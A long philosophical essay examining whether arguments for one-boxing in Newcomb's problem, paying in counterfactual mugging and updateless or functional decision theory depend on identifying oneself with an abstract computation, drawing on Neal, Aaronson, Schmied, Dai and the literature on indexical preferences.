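There is also an argument for one-boxing that a causal decision theorist can accept. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) says that philosophers had overlooked how the predictor could be so accurate. Neal, a statistician, had written a paper on the idea twenty years earlier, but the journal *Mind* rejected it. He credits the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and a blogger who called himself "Count Iblis" with each reaching the idea independently in 2005.

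Neal argues that any part of our memories can affect what we do, so someone can predict a difficult choice only by using almost every detail of our minds to simulate us. If functionalism is right that consciousness depends on how a mind's parts work and not on what they are made of, the simulation is conscious, and you can't tell that you aren't it. If you are, your choice causes the predictor to fill box B or leave it empty. Nozick had defended two-boxing by imagining a friend who can see into both boxes and would advise you to take both. Neal answers that the friend may not exist if you are in the simulation, and that if he does exist and understands the situation, he will advise you to take one.

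Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, reaches the same conclusion from a definition. He defines "you" as anything that is enough to predict your future behaviour, and infers that "a perfect simulation of you is you." He concludes that when you face the boxes, you can't know whether you are the flesh-and-blood person or a version inside the predictor, so you should take one box. His definition is at least as strong as computational identity, because a machine that forecast you as well as you could forecast yourself would count as you, however it did so.

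Aaronson's version uses the disputed premise, but Neal's does not. Neal calls the simulation "another conscious being" and never says that it is the person outside. He needs the simulation to be conscious, because otherwise your own experience would prove that you weren't the simulation. He also needs you to have *self-locating uncertainty*, which means not knowing which person, copy or moment in a known world you are. Finally, he needs the simulated person to care about what happens outside. He suggests that she might sympathize with the real person, or might always have meant to give the money to a worthy charity.

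Let q be your credence that you are the simulation, and suppose that you want the person outside to have the money. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes her to find $1,000,000 in box B. If you aren't, box B is already full or empty, and taking one box costs $1,000. So one-boxing has the higher expected payoff when q × $1,000,000 is greater than (1 − q) × $1,000, or when q exceeds 1/1,001 (about 0.001). The argument therefore requires only a small credence that you are the simulation, although *Outside the Box*, an article from the physics research funder FQxI, presents it as showing that you should always assume you are.

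The argument doesn't require much confidence in machine consciousness either. Suppose you think there is only a 1% chance that a simulation would be conscious, and that if it would, you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real person. Then q, the probability that you are the simulation, is 0.005, which is five times what is needed. The threshold is so low because the disputed box may hold $1,000,000 and the other holds only $1,000. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* uses a version of the problem with only $2,000 in the disputed box. In that version q would have to be greater than a third, so someone who doubted that simulations could be conscious would take both boxes.

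The argument depends much more on whose money you want. If you care only about your own instance, the gain from taking one box disappears, because the simulation gets nothing when somebody outside becomes rich, and the person outside is $1,000 better off taking both boxes. Readers of Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* asked what the simulated person finds when she opens her box, and why the predictor doesn't end the simulation as soon as she has chosen. If it does, she has no time to enjoy anything. In the discussion of his earlier post, Aaronson says he simply assumes your goal is to maximise the earnings of the "you" in the real world.

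The concern doesn't have to be equal, though. If you think you are equally likely to be either one, you only need to value a dollar for the person outside slightly more than a thousandth as much as a dollar for yourself. So Neal's argument uses computationalism about mind, the open-existence claim in the form of doubt about whether you are the simulation, and a much weaker relative of the equal-concern claim. It uses neither the shared-output claim nor computational identity. But a selfish person might accept the argument only because she thinks that the person outside *is* her. She would then be relying on computational identity, and if she gave it up she would have to find another reason to care about the person outside or take both boxes. Someone who wants the money to go to a hospital doesn't need computational identity, because the hospital is the same whichever instance she is.

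### How many predictors need a simulation?

A predictor could be right 60% of the time using only a questionnaire and how you dress. This method doesn't simulate anyone who thinks she is facing two boxes, so q, the probability that you are simulated, is practically zero. The argument from simulation therefore doesn't apply, and a causal decision theorist takes both boxes. An evidential decision theorist still takes one box.

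It is less obvious whether a very accurate predictor would have to run a simulation. Aaronson argues that she would, because you could base your choice on anything about yourself. His imaginary chooser counts the letters in the names of a summer camp, a disliked counsellor and a forbidden snack, gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. Aaronson's argument is that anyone who can reliably predict that choice can predict everything else about the chooser. He calls such a task "you-complete", by analogy with the problems computer scientists call "complete", which are the hardest in their class.

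A reader of Aaronson's post replied that the predictor has to forecast only which box you pick, and might need to model only a small part of your brain. Another doubted that people, with their limited minds, can base a decision on any feature of their experience. These replies are convincing about most people, since someone *could* decide by counting letters but hardly anybody does. One reader also imagined Aaronson's solution becoming famous, in which case the predictor would only have to check whether you had heard of it and agreed with it. Soares similarly remarks that a predictor can work out a simple piece of reasoning without reproducing the reasoner.

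Neal says that anyone who wants us to take the problem seriously as a paradox should at least hint at how the predictor could be so accurate without a simulation or backward causation. This demand is reasonable if the predictor is almost never wrong about people who find the choice hard. It doesn't apply to a predictor with a modest record, or to one that only predicts the choices of philosophers who have published their views on the problem.

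You also can't tell from the predictor's accuracy whether there is a simulation. Neal points out that the predictor might run a perfect simulation and then have a careless assistant who often fills the wrong box. If the assistant makes this mistake 40% of the time, the predictor is right 60% of the time, but you still have reason to wonder whether you are the simulation. If you are, taking one box would raise the outside person's chance of a million from 40% to 60%, so q would have to exceed 1/201, or about 0.005, for taking one box to be the better choice.

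Randomness in the brain might prevent an exact simulation. Neal admits that one may be impossible if quantum effects are crucial to how the brain works, since a quantum state can't be copied without disturbing it. Aaronson thinks that randomness would not by itself make taking both boxes the better choice. If you take one box with probability r, the predictor can fill box B with the same probability, and your expected payoff is $1,000,000 × r + $1,000 × (1 − r). This is highest when r is 1, so you do best by being certain to take one box. The calculation assumes that you can choose r and that the predictor can track it, which a causal decision theorist would dispute once the boxes are in place.

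### The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

In the dilemma of the psychological twins, two players choose at the same time in separate rooms, and there is no predictor. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the problem still has the same structure as Newcomb's. If an evidential decision theorist's twin makes the same choice as her with probability p, cooperating is worth p × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000. She cooperates when p is above 0.5005, which is the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. An exact copy would easily meet this threshold, and so would a sister who usually agreed with her.

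Fiona cooperates because her choice and her twin's depend on the same function. Levinstein and Soares write that the correlation between the twins' acts is "not spurious", and that an agent should take it into account when she imagines acting differently. A causal decision theorist who cares only about her own winnings defects, because she gains $1,000 by defecting whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way and also defects, so they receive $1,000 each.

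In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist has a reason to take one box if she might be the predictor's simulation, because the simulation's choice affects whether the predictor fills the box. Doubt about which player she is gives her no similar reason to cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Neither twin's choice affects what the other does, so defecting brings her an extra $1,000 whichever twin she is.

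As before, she would cooperate if she cared as much about her copy's winnings as about her own. But concern for others doesn't by itself lead her to take one box in Newcomb's problem, as *On Functional Decision Theory* notes, because nobody else's money depends on what she does in front of the boxes. Her concern affects her choice in that problem only if she also suspects that she is the simulation.

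None of these ways of cooperating requires the two players to be the same person. But someone who follows CDT and cares only about herself could use computational identity to justify cooperating. If her copy is her, the copy's winnings are her own, so she has a selfish reason to maximise the total. If the copy is someone else, she has no reason to care about its winnings, and she defects.

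## Testing the arguments for keeping to an earlier policy

In some problems, unlike those examined so far, the agent sees what the predictor has done before she chooses. The policy that looked best before she saw this now requires her to accept a guaranteed loss.

The best known of these is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in a post of the same name. In the version on LessWrong's reference page, a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he pays you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on tails. You hear about the game only after the coin has landed tails, and you will never meet Omega again.

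Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once you have seen tails, paying only costs you $100. This conflict arises even if Omega is imperfect. If he predicts what you would do on tails correctly with probability p, paying is the better policy whenever p is above 0.505. But causal and evidential decision theorists both refuse after seeing tails. Paying causes nothing good, and since you already know that the coin landed tails, it isn't evidence of anything good either.

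Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes has the same structure. The predictor forecasts what you will do if you see both boxes full. If she is right 99% of the time, a policy of taking only box B when both are full, and both boxes when B is empty, is worth $990,010 on average. A policy of always taking both is worth $11,000. But once you can see a million dollars in box B, you get $1,000 more by taking both. The evidential argument for one-boxing no longer helps, because you already know what is in the box.

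*Instant blackmail* is a case in *Stop Doing Decision Theory Without Metaphysics*, a 2026 post by Elias Schmied. Omega knows something embarrassing about you and threatens to publish it unless you pay him $100. Making the threat costs him a little, and he makes it only if he predicts that you will pay. Schmied also imagines that you are an AI and that Omega blackmails you at the moment you are created, so you have had no chance to prepare. Suppose that publication would cost you $1,000, that Omega always carries out his threats, and that his predictions are right 99% of the time. On average, a policy of paying costs you $99 and a policy of refusing costs you $10. But once the threat has arrived, you lose $100 by paying and $1,000 by refusing.

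UDT tells you to pay Omega in the first case, take one box in the second and refuse in the third. As before, it scores each policy π by a sum over possible worlds:

V(π) = Σ P(w) · U(w, π)

Here P(w) is the prior probability of world w, and U(w, π) is the value of what happens in w if you follow π. An agent who updates replaces P(w) with P(w | x), the probability of w given her observation x. In counterfactual mugging, seeing tails reduces her probability of heads from ½ to 0, so the $10,000 drops out of the sum, whereas UDT still counts it because it still uses P(w). The formula doesn't explain why someone who knows that the coin landed tails should still give heads any weight, and people have offered several very different reasons.

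### Commitments made in advance

Someone who hears about the game before the toss can make a binding contract. In Nesov's example, you agree with a third party that you will lose $1,000 if Omega asks for $100 and you don't pay. A causal decision theorist would sign, just as she would promise in advance to take one box. If the coin then lands tails, she pays the $100 to avoid losing $1,000. In Nesov's version of the problem, you learn of the game only after the toss, so you can't make such a contract in time.

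Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, tries to solve this difficulty with a single general commitment. You resolve now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand, even in situations you haven't thought of. He applies this to Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem in which you are dying in the desert and a driver who is an excellent predictor will rescue you only if he predicts that you will pay him $1,000 when you reach the city. Once you are at the cash machine, paying gains you nothing. But you would have committed yourself to paying if you had thought of it, so your general commitment covers the case and you pay. Schmied describes the change as psychological, a kind of loyalty to your past self.

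This passes the substitution test easily. An animalist who made the commitment last year is the same organism as the woman at the cash machine, and a resolution can influence later behaviour whether or not a person is a computation. It would work even if she regarded her past self as a different person, as long as the resolution had changed her motives. But it supports a weaker conclusion than UDT does, because it gives her a reason to become someone who pays, whereas under UDT paying is the rational act. Schmied accepts this, and describes commitment theory as the study of how we should force our future selves to be irrational.

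The general commitment also has limits. A reader of Schmied's post pointed out that it makes you updateless only about things you learn after you make it. If you already know that yesterday's coin landed tails, you have no reason to commit today to paying for it. Yudkowsky objected that a causal decision theorist who makes a grand commitment becomes "Son-of-CDT", the kind of agent that CDT would recommend becoming, which is not the same as an FDT agent. If a predictor examined you last week, nothing you resolve today can change her forecast, so CDT gives you no reason to commit to taking only one of her boxes.

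Schmied replies that this hardly matters for humans, because nobody has predicted us accurately enough to tell whether we would adopt FDT or merely make his commitment. He is probably right about ordinary life, but his reply doesn't help the AI that Omega blackmails as soon as it exists, because that AI has no earlier moment at which to commit itself. Schmied says so in his other post.

Another reader suggested a version that needs no actual commitment. You imagine an ideally rational agent who has only the information you had at some earlier "critical point", and ask what disposition she would adopt. If the critical point is before the toss, she would adopt a disposition to pay. Placing it at the beginning of time would also cover the newly created AI. But the AI can ask why it should be bound by a resolution that nobody made, and loyalty to a past self doesn't answer this because the AI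 has no past self.

### Other branches

The older LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* says UDT recommends paying because your decision can influence both the "heads branch" and the "tails branch" of the universe. Someone might mean this literally. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. If Omega's coin is a quantum device, somebody with your memories is in a branch where it landed heads, and she receives $10,000 if you are the sort of person who pays. If the branches have equal weight, you should pay as long as you value a dollar for her more than one cent for yourself.

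This argument assumes that the other branch exists and that you care about the person in it. It also assumes that your decision settles what Omega predicts there. That is the shared-output claim again or, for an evidential decision theorist, a correlation between branches. In a postscript, Nesov rules out the easiest version of the argument by stipulating that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly all branches. Defenders then have to assume that reality contains more than these branches. Wei Dai, replying to Schmied, says that refusing to update on observations fits very well with the view that all possible worlds exist, since there is then no obvious reason to give the unobserved ones a weight of zero.

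Even this doesn't cover every case. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi and asks you for $100 if the digit is even. Before you work it out, your uncertainty about the digit is like uncertainty about a coin. But if the digit is even, it is even in every possible world, so there is no branch where it is odd and you receive the $10,000. Dai says it seems to make no sense to suppose that impossible worlds exist too.

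You could also care about what happens in other possible worlds without believing that they exist. Schmied dismisses this as a formal trick, arguing that nobody cares about something they don't regard as real at a gut level. That is a claim about human psychology, and someone who did have such preferences wouldn't be mistaken about what exists. But most people who hear about counterfactual mugging don't have these preferences, so an argument that depends on them won't give them a reason to pay.

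Computational identity could matter here to someone who is selfish. On most theories of personal identity, the people in the two branches may both be continuations of the person who existed before the toss, but they are different people. So if you have seen tails and care only about yourself, you have no reason to pay for a stranger to get $10,000. If you are an abstract computation that runs in both branches, the money goes to you. But that computation has to be the program without its memories, because one person remembers tails and the other remembers heads. Soares's claim that there is no further fact about which copy is you doesn't cover this case, because it applied only to copies that had made all the same observations. An altruist who cares about people in other branches has a reason to pay without assuming computational identity.

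### Doubting that the situation is real

The open-existence claim offers another reason to refuse a blackmailer. If you are someone who would refuse, Omega will probably foresee it and never make the threat. So when you seem to be reading the threat, you might suspect that Omega is still deciding whether to send it. Refusing would then make sense, because it would stop him from sending it.

If Omega forecasts your choice with a conscious simulation, you may doubt whether you are the simulation, but this familiar doubt doesn't require computational identity. Schmied sets such predictors aside because FDT is also supposed to apply to crude ones, including some that are right only 60% of the time. (At 60% accuracy, refusing to pay $100 is the better policy only if publication would do less than $150 of harm.) A crude predictor creates nobody with experiences like yours, so your experiences seem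 to prove that the threat is real.

The doubt remains only if you could be something that doesn't need a brain or a simulation to exist. Schmied calls this view Platonism and describes it as the possibility that you are "in the abstract object of the computation that is your decision process". He thinks it is arguably the most natural reading of the diagrams in the FDT paper. He also cites the passage where Fiona says her procedure is "(maybe)" running in her body, and DiGiovanni's charge fits that passage well.

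This reading does use computational identity, or something very close to it. If we deny that premise, you are a particular individual reading a threat, and the abstract procedure is something else. The argument then fails, and neither the shared-output claim nor concern for other instances repairs it. You may be certain that the procedure's output settles Omega's forecast and equally certain that he has already made the threat.

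Soares suggests that the decision procedure is much smaller than the person. If so, the procedure could be present in Omega's reasoning even if your full mind isn't, and "you", in the sense of the procedure, would exist there. Schmied objects that you have access to all your experience, which is overwhelming evidence that somebody is having it. To reach FDT's answer, you would have to ignore this evidence completely, since even a little updating on it would make paying look better than it should. He remarks that this rejects Descartes, who thought that his own thinking was the one thing he couldn't doubt. The people Schmied has discussed it with deny that they need such extreme scepticism. If they are right, they must have a different reason to refuse to pay.

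### Judging the policy directly

The philosopher Christopher Meacham's *cohesive decision theory* does without other branches and doubts about reality. *Stop Doing Decision Theory Without Metaphysics* summarises its advice as "do as you would have bound yourself to do". You don't have to have bound yourself. You ask which policy would have been best to adopt at the outset, and act on it now because it was best. In counterfactual mugging, the argument is:

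1. I should do whatever belongs to the policy that has the highest expected value by my prior beliefs.
2. By my prior beliefs, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.
3. So I should pay.

The conclusion still follows if we add that I am a particular organism, that Omega's model of me is not a person, and that there is no heads branch. The theory includes an agent with beliefs and a set of policies, but no algorithmic self. The second line does need some link between my policy and Omega's forecast, but we can provide one without claiming anything about what I am. The shared-output claim is enough, and so is evidence that Omega is usually right. I could also suppose that I adopted the policy before he examined me, which would make the link causal.

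The argument also covers the cases that commitments miss, such as a coin that has already landed or a forecast that the predictor has already made. It applies to a newly created AI too, provided that the AI has a suitable prior. If its programmers build it with the knowledge that it is being blackmailed, the best policy by its earliest beliefs is to pay. To refuse, it has to use a prior that it never held, and someone has to specify which one.

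The prior is essential, because judging policies by what you know now gives different results. "Global CDT", proposed by the philosopher Will MacAskill, applies causal reasoning to dispositions and rules as well as acts. Schmied argues that it fails in counterfactual mugging with a deterministic coin, because once you know that the coin landed tails and could never have landed heads, a disposition to pay can only lose you money.

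So the argument depends entirely on its first line, which is a claim about rationality and not about identity. Causal and evidential decision theorists deny that claim, because they see no reason to care how a policy looked before you knew what you know now. One participant in the debate over Schmied's post tried to show that we already accept keeping to an earlier policy in games. The example was a single hand of poker against an alien you will never meet again. The best strategy may require you to roll a die and sometimes fold, and the participant says any game theorist would tell you to obey the die, even when raising has a better expected value.

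Schmied answers that the example seems convincing only because people usually play poker repeatedly. A more basic problem is that, in an equilibrium, a player randomises only between moves that are equally good against her opponent's strategy. If her die roll selects folding, she loses nothing in expectation by folding, whereas she loses $100 for certain by paying Omega. The first line may still be true, but ordinary game theory doesn't establish it.

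### The 2026 dispute over metaphysics

Schmied's main claim in *Stop Doing Decision Theory Without Metaphysics* is that FDT's advice on instant blackmail makes no sense without metaphysics. Ordinary theories can also recommend making yourself into an agent who refuses, so the case distinguishes FDT from them only if you have had no chance to do that. He sees three ways to justify refusing in that case. There may be other branches of reality in which your refusal prevents the threat. There may be only one reality, but refusing changes the past or makes your situation impossible. Or you may be inside the abstract computation. All three are claims about what exists, and he thinks defenders of FDT should state them openly. He believes something of the kind is true.

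Schmied has good evidence that some of FDT's supporters think this way. He quotes Scott Garrabrant, who distinguishes the view that "I am an algorithm" from the view that "I am a physical object" and says that the FDT paper mostly argues for identifying with your algorithm. Rob Bensinger agreed that the paper was mainly about this. Soares, who co-wrote it, has said that "you're flat-out metaphysically wrong" would be a valid objection to his position. Paul Christiano, who defends similar conclusions, has written that he isn't sure whether he is thinking about worlds that don't exist or is in one himself. Schmied finds the paper's professed agnosticism almost deceptive. Dai replied that his own first post on UDT had been explicit about its assumptions, and agreed that the FDT paper had played them down.

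Other participants denied that the recommendation needs any of this. One argued that someone with ordinary views about reality could evaluate acts in an unusual way, counting an act as good because it belongs to the strategy that wins most. Schmied asked how refusing wins for an AI that Omega has just blackmailed, since refusing makes things worse for that AI. The participant answered that, in the AI's model of the world, changing its strategy changes Omega's reasoning, so refusing has the best modelled results. The AI can model this without believing that the modelled situations are real. Its expectations about what it will see depend on what it regards as real, and it fully expects to lose by refusing.

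A second participant compared FDT with CDT. In a deterministic world, a causal decision theorist considers several acts although only one of them is possible, and nobody accuses her of believing that the others take place. Similarly, people use probabilities without believing in a separate universe for each possibility. Schmied replied that the causal decision theorist imagines only situations that she could make actual by choosing them, and that only an FDT agent imagines that her choice could make *her own present situation* impossible. The participant answered that both agents rule out possibilities by choosing, and that they differ in whether they evaluate their options from their present position or from a standpoint that ignores it. Schmied conceded that the difference is a matter of degree, but said that FDT is something like a hundred times more metaphysical than probability theory.

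The same participant distinguished metaphysical claims about the universe from claims about identity, and saw more room for legitimate dispute about identity. In this participant's view, a computational theory of identity makes FDT much easier to understand, but FDT mostly doesn't require it. An FDT agent can be almost certain that she is having experiences and still choose by a rule that ignores this.

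These replies refute the claim that FDT needs metaphysics to be *coherent*. Someone can calculate what would follow from refusing without believing that her refusal alters the past, just as an engineer can calculate what would happen if a sound bridge collapsed. But the replies don't explain why the result should guide someone who knows that the threat is real. Schmied is right that such a person needs a reason, and that pointing to the calculation again doesn't supply one. The reason could, however, be a principle about rationality, such as the first line of the argument from policies. Schmied finds such principles unmotivated without metaphysics, but that is a judgement about their plausibility and doesn't show that no other reason exists.

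Even if he were right, it would not follow that FDT requires computational identity. Of his three justifications, only Platonism makes you an abstract computation. An animalist can believe in other branches, or think that a choice can somehow settle the past, though she would need arguments for either. A third participant proposed instead that possibilities have different weights of existence and that our decisions affect those weights. This is an ambitious theory of reality, but it doesn't specify what makes someone the same person.

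### Do updateless agents end up richer?

The most popular reason for following the earlier policy is that people who do so get more money. If 1,000 people are willing to pay and 1,000 refuse, and half of each group see heads, the payers receive $10,000 each on heads and lose $100 each on tails, for a total gain of $4,950,000. The refusers get nothing. With transparent boxes, about 990 of 1,000 one-boxers find a million dollars, compared with about 10 of 1,000 two-boxers.

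The LessWrong post *You're Not One "You"* argues that this reasoning is circular. It uses a smaller version of counterfactual mugging, in which you win $2 on heads if and only if a nearly perfect predictor foresees that you would pay $1 on tails. It then divides your role among three people. Alice accepts the game before the toss. Bob receives the $2 on heads if the predictor foresees that Clare would pay $1 on tails. Alice cares equally about Bob and Clare, who each care only about themselves.

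Alice wants Clare to be someone who pays, because this is worth ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50 to the people Alice cares about. Bob wants it too. But once the coin has landed tails, Clare would lose a dollar for Bob's sake, so she refuses. Nobody would call her irrational. The post suggests that the original problem is the same, except that the three people are much more alike. We can treat you before the toss, you on seeing heads and you on seeing tails as distinct agents who may want different things. If each tries to do the best for her own possible futures, the one who sees tails has no more reason to pay than Clare does.

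People who praise UDT because its followers are richer on average are taking that average from Alice's position. If we count only people who have seen tails, payers have lost $100 and refusers have lost nothing. Among people looking at two full boxes, two-boxers leave with $1,001,000 and one-boxers with $1,000,000. Among people whom Omega has blackmailed, those who pay lose $100 and those who refuse lose $1,000. It is circular to argue that Alice's position is the right one because UDT does best from it. The post adds that it would also be circular to defend EDT by appealing to results among people with the same evidence.

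A commenter noted that Caspar Oesterheld, who also writes about decision theory, had already made a similar point about the lack of performance metrics for decision theories. We need a measure of performance to say that one theory performs better than another, and the rival theories disagree about which measure is appropriate. The post's author acknowledged that this point doesn't depend on dividing a person into several agents. Someone certain that she is one person throughout still has to decide whether to judge her choice by the prospects she had before the toss or by those she has now.

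The story of Alice, Bob and Clare also shows that computational identity contributes little to this argument. Ordinary theories already say that the person before the toss is the person who sees tails. For an animalist, for example, a single organism takes the place of Alice and Clare. But it doesn't follow that the person who sees tails should now give weight to a $10,000 prize she knows she won't receive. People can abandon plans when they learn more and still be the same people, so being the same person as your earlier self doesn't commit you to weighing the possibilities as she did.

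The choice between measures makes no difference in a variant that commenters call the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Omega asks you for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if he predicts that you would have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who would pay on both sides gains $9,900 however the coin lands, and someone who would refuse on both sides gains nothing. Payers therefore do better among people who have seen heads, among people who have seen tails, and on average.

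This variant is stronger evidence for following a policy than counterfactual mugging is, but a causal decision theorist can resist it. Once she has seen heads, her prize depends on what she would have done on tails, and paying now doesn't change that. She can reply, as two-boxers usually do, that Omega is rewarding people for being irrational. An evidential decision theorist may pay, because paying on heads is good evidence that she would have paid on tails. So the variant resembles the dilemma of the twins, with your response to the other result in place of the twin. It gives you a reason to coordinate your responses when you benefit on each result from your response to the other, but it doesn't show that you should accept a pure loss on tails for the sake of a gain on heads.

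### Are policies and acts separate questions?

In the discussion of Schmied's post on commitment, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran suggested that the two sides may be using different measures and so may not disagree. He thinks that CDT and FDT are both right, and that CDT tells us which act is rational while FDT tells us which decision algorithm it is rational to have. Newcomb problems show that the best algorithm doesn't always produce the rational act. He compares this to the conflict in ethics between judging each act by its consequences and judging the general rules people follow.

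Schmied replied that FDT's defenders make the stranger claim that the act that is locally worse for the agent really is the correct one. Yudkowsky objected that Easwaran had misdescribed the theory. An FDT agent takes her algorithm as given and asks what its output should be, which is a question about what to do now. She doesn't imagine replacing the algorithm with another one.

A LessWrong essay that defends UDT, without claiming it is perfect, gives a fuller answer to the proposal. People usually test a decision theory by describing an agent's beliefs and options at one moment and asking what she should do. The essay proposes instead putting a complete decision procedure into the problem, letting the predictor consult it, and seeing what happens. This can show that some agents would never face the situation described. Suppose that in the transparent problem the predictor considers what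 you would do on seeing box B empty, and is never wrong. An agent who would leave the $1,000 even then never sees an empty box, so it seems unfair to criticise her for losing $1,000 in a situation that her own way of choosing rules out.

We therefore can't evaluate the act properly without knowing which procedure produced it, so the two questions are less separate than Easwaran says. The essay requires an agent's beliefs to be *calibrated*, meaning that they match what happens when we put her procedure into the problem. On one definition of calibration, a predictor may consult the procedure about an observation that nobody makes, and UDT gets the best average result. On a stricter definition, even the imagined agent must have accurate beliefs about whether she is imaginary, which rules out many of the problems that favour UDT. The author prefers the first definition because it covers more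 problems, but acknowledges that both capture something important.

This doesn't fully escape the charge of circularity. Alice measures success by comparing procedures' average results across a whole problem, and a causal decision theorist needn't accept that measure. UDT also needs a prior to work out which policy is best, whereas CDT and EDT need only the agent's current beliefs (plus some causal information for CDT). The essay's author counts this as a real drawback of UDT.

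Another argument in the essay concerns what an agent is. An animal's heart, teeth and instincts serve common purposes, and we recognise an agent by this kind of cooperation among its parts. Its decisions should cooperate in the same way. If you should be a person who pays, according to one theory applied before the toss, but should refuse, according to another applied after it, then following both would mean working against yourself. You might pay for a contract to restrain your later self, who would then look for a way out of it. On this view, good advice should serve purposes that your decisions share, so advice about policies and advice about acts ought to agree.

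The unity this argument requires is a shared purpose among one agent's decisions. The author never says that the agent is an abstract computation, and an organism's decisions can share a purpose as well as a program's can. But the argument doesn't establish that you should pay Omega, because your decisions could share the purpose of doing well in whichever world turns out to be real. The author allows that the result of the coin toss can determine what you care about, and says that an agent who wants good results only in the real world may refuse to pay.

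## The objection from self-regarding values

The commenter in the 2024 forum discussion guessed that people distrust these arguments because they neglect indexicality. *Indexical utility* means preferences that you can state only with words such as "I", "here" and "now". Most people have such preferences. A woman may give a lot to charity and still care more about stopping her own headache than a stranger's. The objection is that UDT cannot represent this preference, so anyone who adopts it must first give up part of what she wants. Computational identity seems to avoid the problem, because a selfish person has reason to help her copies if they are all her.

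### Knowing every fact except which one is you

Philosophers first studied these words in connection with belief. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper whose torn sack was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each trip round the counter, and eventually he realised that the sack was his own. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. But Sider's teaching handout *Perry on the Essential Indexical* points out that something in his beliefs must have changed, because he stopped following the trail. He had acquired the belief "I am making a mess". Perry calls beliefs about where one is, when it is and who one is "locating beliefs" (Cohen 2008, *Perry*, also a handout).

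In another 1979 paper, the philosopher David Lewis imagined two gods who know every truth about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Yet neither god knows which of the two he is, and he couldn't learn it from any further fact about the world. Lewis concluded that believing something means attributing a property to yourself, such as living on the tallest mountain, and he treated desire the same way.

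Suppose a traveller is about to leave a gift on one of the mountains, and each god wants it for himself. They agree about every fact and would express their wish in the same words, but they want different things to happen. Until a god finds out which one he is, he can't restate his wish as a wish about which mountain gets the gift.

Some philosophers deny that action requires indexical thoughts. Ruth Millikan's *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990) argues that to act on a thing, we don't generally have to take account of the relation between a word like "I" and what it refers to. Perry's *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022) still maintains that some indexicals are essential in the sense he intended. The objection to UDT doesn't depend on which of them is right, because it relies only on the gods' conflict of interest, which would still exist if the gods' thoughts about themselves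 worked as Millikan believes.

### Utility for worlds and utility for places in them

A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. An ordinary function, U(w), depends only on a complete description of a world w. An indexical function, U(w, i), also depends on which individual i in that world is "me". Philosophers call the pair (w, i) a *centred world*.

We can usually do without i. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, gives the example of two nationalists from different countries who both believe "my country right or wrong". If each replaces "my country" with the country's name, they have different preferences about the world, and neither preference is indexical. Similarly, a selfish woman called Ann can want Ann to be rich. But this doesn't work if there are two exact copies of Ann and neither knows which one she is.

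UDT uses a utility function over worlds, U(w). In the formula V(π) = Σ P(w) · U(w, π), the policy π helps determine what happens in w, but no term specifies which person in w is the agent. *SUDT*, a 2014 LessWrong post, makes this explicit in a simplified updateless theory that assigns an outcome to each combination of a world and a policy, and a utility to each outcome.

### The red room and the blue room

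Suppose that two exact copies of a woman wake up with their eyes shut, one in a red room and one in a blue room. Both know that the copy in the red room can pay $1 to give the copy in the blue room $2. Each wants money for herself and is indifferent to the other.

Before a copy opens her eyes, she thinks she is equally likely to be in either room. To her, a policy of paying if the room is red is worth:

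½ × (−$1) + ½ × $2 = +$0.50

Then she opens her eyes and sees red. The policy is now worth −$1 to her, because the $2 will go to somebody else. Before that, she would have signed a contract to pay, but now she would want to get out of it.

Wei Dai used a similar case in the discussion of *Where do selfish values come from?* (Dai 2011). An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist hopes that this copy will choose the two units, but the copy will take the one for itself. Dai was replying to a reader who doubted that counterfactual mugging has a right answer. The copying case is a cleaner test than counterfactual mugging because both copies actually exist, so the woman in the red room can't defend her refusal by saying that nobody would receive the money.

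An updateless agent's choice here depends on the U(w) we give it. If U(w) is the total money the copies have, paying adds $1 and the agent pays. If U(w) is the money in the red room alone, the agent refuses. UDT therefore allows an agent to care more about some copies than others, as Dai has since pointed out, but the weights must stay fixed for all time, whatever the agent observes. The selfish woman's weights change, because she starts by caring equally about both rooms and ends by caring only about the red one.

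The objection doesn't apply when nobody has to make a sacrifice. In the dilemma of the twins, each is richer if both cooperate, so an agent who follows FDT cooperates for her own sake. When someone on LessWrong suggested that FDT and CDT differ only in how much an agent values her copies, a defender of FDT gave the twins as a counterexample. The defender added that FDT itself contains no values and that they have to come from a utility function. This is a good reply for the twins, but it doesn't settle the case of the two rooms, because an updateless theory works only with certain kinds of utility function, which don't include the selfish woman's.

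### If both copies are you

Computational identity gives the woman in the red room a selfish reason to pay. If she is an abstract computation running in both rooms, the money in the blue room is also hers, so by paying she loses $1 in one room and gains $2 in the other.

This works only if the same program counts as one person even when its instances receive different inputs. One copy remembers red and the other blue, so, as with the two results of Omega's coin toss, we would have to identify the woman with her program apart from its data. *Another attempt to explain UDT* doesn't go that far. It advises thinking of yourself as being in both situations only "until you learn which it is", and the woman in the red room has learned that. Besides, memory and experience belong to the data, and theories of psychological continuity treat them as central to being the same person.

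She must also care about all her instances, which doesn't follow from their being her. As the philosopher Derek Parfit observed, people would rather have had a painful operation yesterday than face one later today, even if yesterday's was much longer. Both operations happen to the same person, and the preference depends on when "now" is. The woman could likewise agree that she exists in both rooms and still want the money *here*. Computational identity can at most deal with preferences about "I", not those about "here" and "now".

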